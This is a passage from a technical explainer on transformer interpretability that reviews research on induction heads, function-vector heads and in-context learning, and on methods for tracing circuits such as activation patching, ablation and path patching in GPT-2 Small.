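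The cause may instead lie in the previous-token head. Ignoring normalisation, the induction head's keys are a linear function of what the previous-token head wrote. If B's previous-token head put only a third of its attention on the preceding token and the rest on the start of the text, the match score would fall from 6 to 2 with no change to the induction head's weights. Giving B's induction head the attention pattern from A would restore the output, but so would repairing the previous-token head, so we have to intervene on each head separately to find out which one differs.

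Longer texts widen the gap. With 1,000 positions, one match and the same scores, A's share drops to 29% and B's to 0.7%. A would need a score of about 10.7 to get back to 98%. Two models that behave alike on short prompts may therefore diverge on long ones. The effect is weaker in real heads, because most positions can score far below the match.

A lower match score isn't always a defect. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) treats the circuit as a statistical estimator. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last few tokens. Previous theoretical work had described induction heads as counting this way, using only exact matches. But long exact matches are rare, and strict counting gives probability zero to any continuation that never followed one.

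Their circuit compares the last $k$ tokens with the $k$ tokens before each earlier position. One first-layer head for each distance copies the token one step back, two steps back and so on. If $n_s$ is the number of places in which the two contexts agree, and $\beta$ is the strength of each match, the probability of token $w$ is

$$P(w) = \frac{\sum_{s:\, x_s = w} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_s e^{\beta n_s}}.$$

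When $\beta$ is very large, only exact matches count. At moderate values, partial matches also count, but with exponentially less weight. Suppose $k = 2$ and the text contains one full match, followed by "x", and ten half matches, each followed by "y". With $\beta = 3$, the full match has weight 403 and each half match has weight 20, so "x" gets 67%. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 7.4 and 2.7, and "x" gets only 21%. Two models with the same wiring but different $\beta$ can therefore predict different tokens, and which prediction is right depends on the text.

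A start token adds a second kind of smoothing. Because it is the same in every text, attention to it can add a constant $\alpha$ to the count of every possible next token. For example, with a vocabulary of five tokens, $\alpha = 1$ and a context seen once, the token that followed that context gets a probability of 2/6 instead of 1, and the other four get 1/6 each.

D'Angelo and colleagues proved that suitable weights implement these estimates and checked whether training produces such weights. They trained two-layer transformers, including a standard version with an MLP and normalisation, on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on the previous two. The attention patterns matched the prediction. When contexts with the same most recent token tended to have similar continuations, a version with only two trainable numbers, one for each distance, did as well as the fully trained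 models. But the vocabulary had five tokens, so the experiments are weak evidence of how far the heads of large language models smooth in this way.

### Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

In a large model, MLP layers and the many possible paths between heads make it hard to verify the circuit from the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* therefore defines an induction head by what it does on a random sequence that repeats. The basic procedure is:

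1. Draw $n$ tokens at random from the vocabulary and write the sequence twice.
2. Run the model and record each head's attention pattern and output.
3. For each token in the second copy, measure how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average is the prefix-matching score.
4. Measure how much the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens. This gives the copying score.
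5. Repeat with new sequences and average. The original study used ten.

With $A$ for the attention pattern, the prefix-matching score on one sequence is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\; i+1}.$$

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 with $n = 50$, so even a score of 0.2 is far above chance. Varying $n$ is also useful, because if every sequence had 50 tokens, a head that always attended 49 positions back would get a perfect score without matching any tokens.

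Using random tokens rules out other explanations. In ordinary text, a simple copying head might attend to "Varga" after "Mrs" because names often follow titles. Random tokens have no such patterns, so the only useful clue to the next token is that the sequence has occurred before. Elhage and colleagues had already shown that the heads of their two-layer model pass this test on a sequence repeated three times, even though the sequence looks nothing like the training text.

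In small attention-only models, a head's prefix-matching score also correlates well with a sum based on the model's weights. Computing this sum involves multiplying out the matching table between the head and each earlier head, scaling each table by how consistently the earlier head attends to the previous token, and adding up the diagonal of the result. The correlation links the behavioural definition to the mechanism, but only for models in which both can be measured.

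*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes three high-scoring heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, chosen because they do different things on meaningful text:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head predicted repeated names and phrases in the opening of a Harry Potter novel by attending to their earlier occurrences. The translation head was given a passage in English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. The pattern-matching head was given lines made from four templates, with each line followed by a colon and its template's number. At the colon after "January bird", it attended mainly to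 lines such as "April fish", which has the same form, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. In tests on similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions.

The last two heads can complete a pair of tokens even when the earlier pair is only similar, such as a translation with the same word order. This requires little change to the circuit. If earlier layers give the French "chat" and the English "cat" similar vectors, a QK circuit that favours equal vectors will also give this pair a high score, and an OV circuit that copies meaning could promote the English translation of the word after "chat". Literal copying would then be the special case in which the earlier and later pairs are identical. This is a hypothesis about the large model, since the researchers could not trace the circuit there, and they describe the three heads as anecdotal examples.

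### What the scores can miss

Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, and *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) treats them as separate steps. A head can match prefixes without copying, and a search that uses only the prefix-matching score will still count it as an induction head. The translation head comes close to this, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of 0.20. It doesn't always raise the correct word's logit directly, perhaps because later layers have to process its output first.

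The scores also form a continuum, with no natural cut-off between induction heads and the rest. In the small models of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a fairly distinct group of heads scores high, but the distribution is less sharp in the larger models. A threshold of 0.4 would count a head that scores 0.41 in model A but not one that scores 0.39 in model B, so comparing head counts could show a difference where there is almost none. Comparing the whole distributions avoids this.

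A high score doesn't reveal the mechanism either. The LessWrong forum post *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that the two founding papers use the term "induction head" for different things. Elhage and colleagues describe a mechanism in a toy model, while the later paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. Readers often combine the two definitions and conclude that researchers have established the mechanism in large models.

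The post also warns that a head may do something else on natural text and use induction only when nothing better is available. Four heads in GPT-2 Small are in the top 10% on both scores. When the model correctly fills in a name at the end of a sentence about two people, two of these heads copy the name into the answer, while the other two influence the answer through later heads. The reverse error also occurs, as a discussion below the post mentions heads in GPT-2 Small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction tests.

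Heads that score high can still behave differently when a phrase occurs more than twice, and a test with only two copies of a sequence can't detect this difference. Saanum (2025) gave a language model a phrase from Shakespeare seven times in a row and examined four high-scoring heads. One preferred the most recent repetition, another preferred the first, and two spread their attention over all of them. After Saanum scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads learned to ignore it. If a prompt pairs the same word with one continuation early on and another later, a model that relies on heads preferring the most recent occurrence would tend towards the later continuation, while one that relies on heads preferring the first occurrence would tend towards the earlier one.

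### How the circuit forms in minimal models

An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, which doesn't help with induction until another head reads it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how both heads form during training despite this dependence, using a model small enough to analyse exactly. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. It reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label.

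They proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training changes the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is. In their experiments, just three of these ended up with large values, and together they form an induction head:

- a first-layer weight that makes each label attend to the item before it
- a second-layer weight that makes the final item attend to the label whose recorded item matches
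- an output weight that turns the retrieved label into the answer

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way and slightly faster.

The three always emerge in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them. Untrained attention averages everything in the text, and this average contains a little of the correct label, so the output weight can start to learn at once. Once it has grown, better matching in the second layer starts to improve predictions. The second layer has a faint signal to match on even before training, because each label's average includes the item before it. When the matching is in place, sharpening the first layer's attention greatly improves predictions, so previous-token attention soon develops.

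The whole process takes time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it. The proof of the order and timing also assumes that the vectors for all items and labels are orthogonal and that the question always concerns the last pair. Natural text satisfies neither condition. The order is still a reason for caution when comparing checkpoints, because a low prefix-matching score may mean that the previous-token head has not yet formed, even though the later head can already match.

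The training data also affect when induction heads form in real language models. Chen, Luo and Pan (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026) studied four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters and public training checkpoints. They estimated which training samples most affected the weights of particular heads, then retrained the models during the period when these heads normally form. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the induction heads or weakened them for a time, while repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

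The influential samples were often highly repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX source and strings of the same few characters. Samples that influenced one induction head tended to influence others too. Yet the prefix-matching scores eventually reached similar levels whether Chen and colleagues had removed the samples or repeated them. At this scale, the amount of repetitive data could explain why one model has stronger induction heads than another at the same early checkpoint, but it is less likely to explain a difference between two fully trained models.

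## How much in-context learning induction heads account for

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. If so, differences between induction heads would be a natural first place to look for an explanation when two models use the same prompt differently. Later experiments have supported part of the paper's claim and contradicted another part, largely because researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two different things.

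### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning more commonly means few-shot performance. The prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to complete the last one. Performance is the share of answers it gets right. This usage became popular with OpenAI's GPT-3.

The other meaning of in-context learning is that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. A model's loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines its in-context learning score as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token of a text and the average loss at the 500th. By the 50th token, a model can usually tell the language and the type of document, so the score measures what it gains from the more specific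 content that follows. A score of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the correct token is typically $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

Although this score doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, it doesn't isolate any particular ability. A model could do well on it by predicting names that recur in a text, even if it couldn't learn a task from examples.

### The phase change

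The Anthropic researchers followed 34 models through training, with one training run per model. The small models had one to six layers, and only some included MLPs. A series of full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, the score rises abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stays there. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appear in the same window. The one-layer model never develops induction heads, and its score stays low. The researchers call this abrupt change the phase change. It also produces a small bump in the training loss. Few individual abilities have a large enough effect to be visible in the loss curve, because it averages over all kinds of tokens.

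The fact that the heads and the score rise together is the first of six arguments. The researchers graded the evidence from each one by type of model. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the score rise together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
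| Making induction easier shifts the rise | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| The heads do more than literal copying | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should improve prediction | Weak, mechanistic | No evidence | No evidence |
| Small and large models look alike | No evidence | No evidence | Analogy |

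The evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, is strong and causal in both kinds of small model. For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence as medium, partly because it identifies heads that visibly help with particular texts.

The correlation in the first argument has other possible explanations. Models may first learn to combine heads from different layers during the phase change. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and the others could also contribute to the score. The training settings and data seem less likely explanations, since no scheduled change in the settings coincides with the phase change, and it also occurred when the researchers trained small models only on books. The evidence is also thinner for the full-scale models. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so a coincidence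 in timing would be less surprising.

### Explaining a difference between two checkpoints

The researchers also compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were on tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. For example, "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and appears several times, and the later checkpoint is much better at predicting the last token, "leys". It is worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model predicts the first token of that name again.

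This is an early example of using a circuit to explain why two models respond differently to the same text. General improvement would explain "leys" but not "Potter". An induction head explains both, because it raises the probability of whatever token followed the current one last time, whether or not that token is correct this time. But the researchers present the passage only as an illustration, and comparing the predictions doesn't show that the heads caused the difference.

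For a more systematic comparison, they recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, which gave a vector of 10,000 losses per checkpoint. These vectors can be compared across models of any size or architecture, as long as the models divide text into the same tokens. They also contain information that the average loss leaves out, since two models with the same average can do well on entirely different tokens.

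The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to plot every checkpoint in two dimensions. Every model's path turns sharply during the phase change except the one-layer model's.

To connect this turn to individual heads, they removed heads one at a time and checked whether the resulting change in the losses lay along the direction of the phase change. Here is an invented example with two tokens and two heads:

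| | Loss on "leys" | Loss on "Potter" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Later checkpoint | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Later checkpoint without head X | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Later checkpoint without head Y | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Between the checkpoints, the losses change by (−2.0, +1.0). Removing X changes them by (+1.6, −0.8), which undoes 80% of that difference. Removing Y harms the model more, changing the losses by (+1.0, +2.0), but this change is at right angles to the difference between the checkpoints (their dot product is −2.0 + 2.0 = 0), so Y explains none of it.

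In the small attention-only models, the removals suggested that induction heads caused the phase change. The exception was a head in the six-layer model that developed in the second half of training. It was not an induction head, but removing it also had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. The researchers could not say what this head does.

### What determines when the heads form

If two models go through the phase change at different times, they will differ for a while even if they end up alike. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the settings that determine the timing. They trained small models from scratch, varying the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes before each update of its weights). With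 batch size $B$ and context size $C$, induction heads begin to form after about

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

training tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. The number of parameters made no significant difference, even when they included existing models with up to 7 billion.

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Increasing the batch to 512 raises this to about 407 million. The larger batch needs fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800, but each update uses 32 times as much text. Two models that differ only in batch size could therefore have different induction heads after training on the same amount of text.

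The formula doesn't carry over exactly to other training set-ups. The small models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* saw about a million tokens per update, in contexts of 8,192 tokens. For these settings, the formula puts the phase change at a little under 0.4 billion tokens, but it happened at about 1 to 3 billion. The models' context was four times the longest that Aoyama and colleagues tried, and their learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the heads.

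Aoyama and colleagues varied how many training sequences contained repeated pairs of tokens while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads but didn't significantly change when they began to form. With too little repetition, or with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

Few public models let researchers observe this stage. Aoyama and colleagues note that the earliest checkpoint of the OLMo models they considered came after 4 billion tokens, by which point the induction heads had probably formed. They used Pythia instead because it was the only model family they knew of with early enough checkpoints.

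### Changing the architecture and removing heads

The second of the six arguments replaces observation with an experiment. The researchers changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed a previous-token head, by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a value between 0 and 1. If that value were 0.2, the new key at "Varga" in "Mrs Varga" would be 20% the original key at "Varga" and 80% the key at "Mrs". The researchers call this mixture a smeared key. A query for "Mrs" could then match the key at "Varga" directly.

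If induction heads cause the rise in the score, smearing the keys should make the rise occur even with one layer, and sooner with two. Both happened. If the heads had been only one of several major causes, part of the rise might have stayed at its original time. But a smeared key could also help with other computations that depend on the preceding token. The researchers conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the score, which allows for larger models using other mechanisms as well.

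The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from removing attention heads from trained models. The paper reports more than 50,000 removals across heads and checkpoints, with the effect of each measured on 10,000 examples. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

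MLP layers make these results harder to interpret. An MLP layer might use two heads but work with either one alone, so removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant. Removing a head can also disturb an MLP layer by changing its usual input, even if the head contributes nothing useful.

Removing most of the other heads raised the score. According to the researchers, a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the context. Damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, so the gap between the 50th and the 500th token widens even though the model has got worse. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one model uses context better than another.

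These removals were not performed on the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads to test, and each test takes more compute, so the total compute grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Testing a model ten times larger takes about 21 times as much compute.

### From small models to large ones

The three remaining arguments are meant to close this gap. One is based on the induction heads that also translate or match abstract patterns, but we can infer little from a few selected heads about what share of in-context learning such heads account for.

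Induction heads search the text for a similar situation and predict that what followed it will follow again. This is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which generally improves with more examples, so a model with induction heads should predict better as a text gets longer. In the two-layer attention-only model, the researchers also saw no other mechanism that could account for the improvement. Neither point shows how much the heads contribute in a model with many layers and MLPs.

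The last argument is that small and large models look alike in every measurement, so the simplest assumption is that they work alike. But large models have many more heads and could support kinds of composition that small ones can't. If these also formed during the phase change, the curves would look the same, and induction heads might account for less than half of the improvement.

It is puzzling that the score after the phase change is about 0.4 nats both for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. The scores remain similar when measured between token positions other than 50 and 500. The larger model predicts better throughout the text, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. Because the score is nearly the same for both models, it can't explain why the larger one is so much better. The similar scores also don't prove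 that both models use the same mechanism, since a further 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain for a model that already predicts well at token 50.

### Function-vector heads

A different kind of head turns out to matter more for few-shot tasks. A function-vector head has an output that encodes the task demonstrated by the examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They identified function-vector heads with a method from earlier work:

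1. Run the model on many prompts that each contain ten examples of the same task, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing and the task is no longer clear.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the average from the first step, and measure how much the output for the correct answer rises.

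A head scores high if its average output alone makes the model more likely to perform the task. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs is a function vector. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, most of their models, though not Pythia 2.8B, recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to shuffling.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. Yet the two scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks in the same range for function-vector score.

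This relationship makes removal experiments harder to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with their averages, then tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. As in earlier studies, removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads reduced it even more. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy. The difference between these two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were about equal.

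*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Function-vector heads, however, contribute more to few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason why their conclusions differ from those of earlier work.

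The two meanings don't explain all the differences between the results. The advantage of induction heads on the loss measure shrinks in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either group affected that measure no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that induction heads account for almost all in-context learning by that measure in small attention-only models. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have MLP layers, and Yin and Steinhardt did not remove heads that scored high on both measures, so neither experiment directly replicates the other.

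Training checkpoints suggest another connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores, which then decline. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when the induction heads appear and continues to rise long after their scores have levelled off.

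They propose two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more effective one, which then replaces it. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The second explanation does not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores has a large effect. Testing the first requires interfering with induction during training.

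### Training a model to copy less

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on every token that had followed the same preceding token earlier in the context, because an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. They call the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

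The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens ended up 66% lower than the other model's. To check whether this was just because HAPAX learned from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues also trained a model that ignored the same number of tokens, but chosen at random. At step 5,000, this model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX.

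They tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, in which the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. In some of these tasks, however, only a few answers are possible, so the correct one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second test in which it never did:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, examples chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
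| All 34 tasks, correct answer not in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, examples chosen freely | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, correct answer not in the examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

Overall, the ability to do abstractive tasks survived with far less copying, and it began to develop at about the same point in training. But the higher figure of 22.1% probably doesn't mean that HAPAX makes models better at these tasks. The method removes the loss where a token is followed by the same continuation as before, and keeps it where the continuation is new. The model can therefore reduce its loss by making earlier continuations less likely, so the training actively discourages copying. In a few-shot prompt, every answer follows the same kind of separator, so earlier answers are also earlier continuations. A model that avoids them will do better when the correct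 answer is new and worse when it has already appeared, which matches the reversal on the sentence-level tasks.

The attention heads fit this interpretation. After ordinary training, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Under HAPAX only one did, and it developed gradually. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the token to be copied, compared with only two in the ordinary model.

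Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks. This weakens the idea that they need strong induction heads as a precursor. Induction heads could still be a precursor, though, because some prefix matching remained, and weak induction heads might be enough for function-vector heads to start forming.

The experiment also gives the clearest evidence of what the loss-based score measures. Under ordinary training, the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token widened suddenly, as in the phase change, while under HAPAX the score got worse over time. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at texts where copying could predict neither token, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model as well, and the two models no longer differed significantly. Most of the jump in the score thus seems to reflect copying, so the jump is poor evidence of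 when a model learns to do tasks from examples.

These results come mainly from one training run per method, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The models also perform poorly in absolute terms. The ordinary model translated 4.3% of single words correctly and the HAPAX model 6.1%, so it is unclear whether more demanding few-shot abilities would survive equally well.

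### Giving a model more practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the opposite experiment, encouraging induction heads to see whether few-shot performance improves. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with and without added snippets. In one version, each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. About half of the training examples came with a snippet at first, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text.

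Training on the snippets made almost no difference on 14 standard benchmarks. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. The snippets also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets reliably increased induction activity without making the models depend on it more, but their detailed measurements vary with model size. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers when training included snippets. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks and more heads with positive copying scores (12 compared with 6), so the snippets may have failed to strengthen the heads at that size.

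To test dependence, they removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the resulting percentage change in average performance on the simpler few-shot tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text only: induction heads | Natural text only: random heads | With repeated snippets: induction heads | With repeated snippets: random heads |
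|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads always hurts more than removing random ones, and it hurts the models trained only on natural text the most. Sabry and Belz infer that these models rely on a few necessary heads, while the models trained with snippets spread the work across heads that can replace one another. The evidence for this is weak above the smallest model size. Measured against random removals, the effect at 0.5 billion parameters is larger in the model trained with snippets (14.1 points compared with 10.4), and at a billion parameters the effects differ by only 3.6 points. A 17% gain from removing random heads also suggests considerable noise.

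Sabry and Belz's finding that induction heads mattered for few-shot tasks seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. However, Sabry and Belz chose the heads by induction score alone, so they may have included some that also act as function-vector heads. Several of their tasks also require the model to pick out or capitalise a word from the prompt, where copying helps directly.

A difference in prefix-matching scores between models A and B doesn't establish that one relies on induction more than the other. If the prompts depend on repeated names or phrases, induction heads are reasonable to examine first. If the prompts demonstrate a task whose answer isn't in the text, function-vector heads are better candidates, and the comparison should involve removing each group while keeping the heads that belong to both.

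## Tracing the heads behind one behaviour

Researchers can score every head for induction because they know in advance what an induction head does. For most behaviours they don't know which heads matter, so they start from the model's output and work backwards:

1. Choose a prompt that produces the behaviour and a minimally changed prompt that doesn't.
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour.
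3. Replace one component's output at a time and record how far that number moves.
4. Work out which of the important components act through which others.
5. Disable everything else and test whether the remaining circuit still produces the behaviour.

The classic example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how this model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

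### Patching one component at a time

Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 on the original (clean) prompt and −2 on the changed one. Activation patching then takes three runs. The first processes the clean prompt and stores every component's output. The second processes the changed prompt as it is. The third processes the changed prompt again, but with one head's output replaced by the stored one. If the logit difference in the third run is 2.5, the head's recovery is

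$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{changed}}{\text{clean} - \text{changed}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75.$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the original behaviour completely. A negative value means the head pushes towards the wrong answer. The recoveries of all heads don't have to add up to 1, because if one head acts entirely through another, patching either restores the same part of the behaviour, and the sum counts it twice.

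Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed on this same task, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, that the result depends on how one changes the prompt. Some studies add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, which is convenient when no natural substitute has the same number of tokens. But noise produces internal states the model never encountered in training. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name into the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the names are swapped, these heads behave the same way, with the roles of the two names reversed. When noise is added, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide their attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49).

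The results also depend on which word one changes. Swapping the second "John" revealed only one of the three most important copying heads. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with other names revealed all three with almost every variant of the method. Zhang and Nanda suggest that each change traces different information through the model and recommend trying several.

They recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. On the swapped prompts, the original answer has an average probability of only 0.03, so patching in a head that works against the right answer can lower that probability by at most 0.03. For this reason, the probability metric failed to detect one of two such heads.

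### Removing a component

Ablation doesn't need a matching second prompt. Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, is simple and needs no other data, but zero is an arbitrary value. Suppose a head's output in some direction is always between 4 and 6, depending on which name it has read. Later layers may have adapted to a constant of about 5. Setting the output to zero removes that constant as well as the information about the name, so the resulting damage is poor evidence of how much the name information matters.

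Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here 5, and so removes only what varies. Wang and colleagues preferred it because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept the information that some name is repeated, since every one of them repeats a name. Mean ablation therefore depends on the choice of reference sentences, much as patching depends on the choice of changed prompt.

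Of these methods, patching from a well-matched prompt keeps the model closest to its ordinary states and isolates one difference between the prompts. Ablation tests more of what a component does, so it is useful for checking whether a behaviour depends on that component.

### Following the paths between components

Activation patching can show that a head matters without showing how. The head might write the answer directly, or it might change where a later head attends. Path patching distinguishes these cases by replacing the head's output only along chosen paths. The altered output can reach a particular receiver through the residual stream and the MLPs, but all other heads on the way keep their original outputs.

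Wang and colleagues used this to trace the circuit back from the logits, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the right answer. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues later analysed.

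The three helpful heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, so the next question was what directs them there. Patching the paths into their queries identified four earlier heads. Patching the paths into the values of those four led to a further group. The result is a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Record "John" at the word after its first occurrence |
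| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first and signal the same thing |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and steer later heads away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | Attend from the end to "Mary" and raise its logit |
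| Negative name movers | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Together, these heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other. The induction heads are unusual here because their output acts mainly as a pointer to the position of the first "John" and doesn't raise the logit of the word after it. A high induction score would not have revealed this role. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

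Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If the model works by ruling out repeated names, a sentence that mentions Mary a second time should cause more errors. Adding such a sentence raised the share of prompts on which the wrong name had the higher logit from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

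### Approximating patches with gradients

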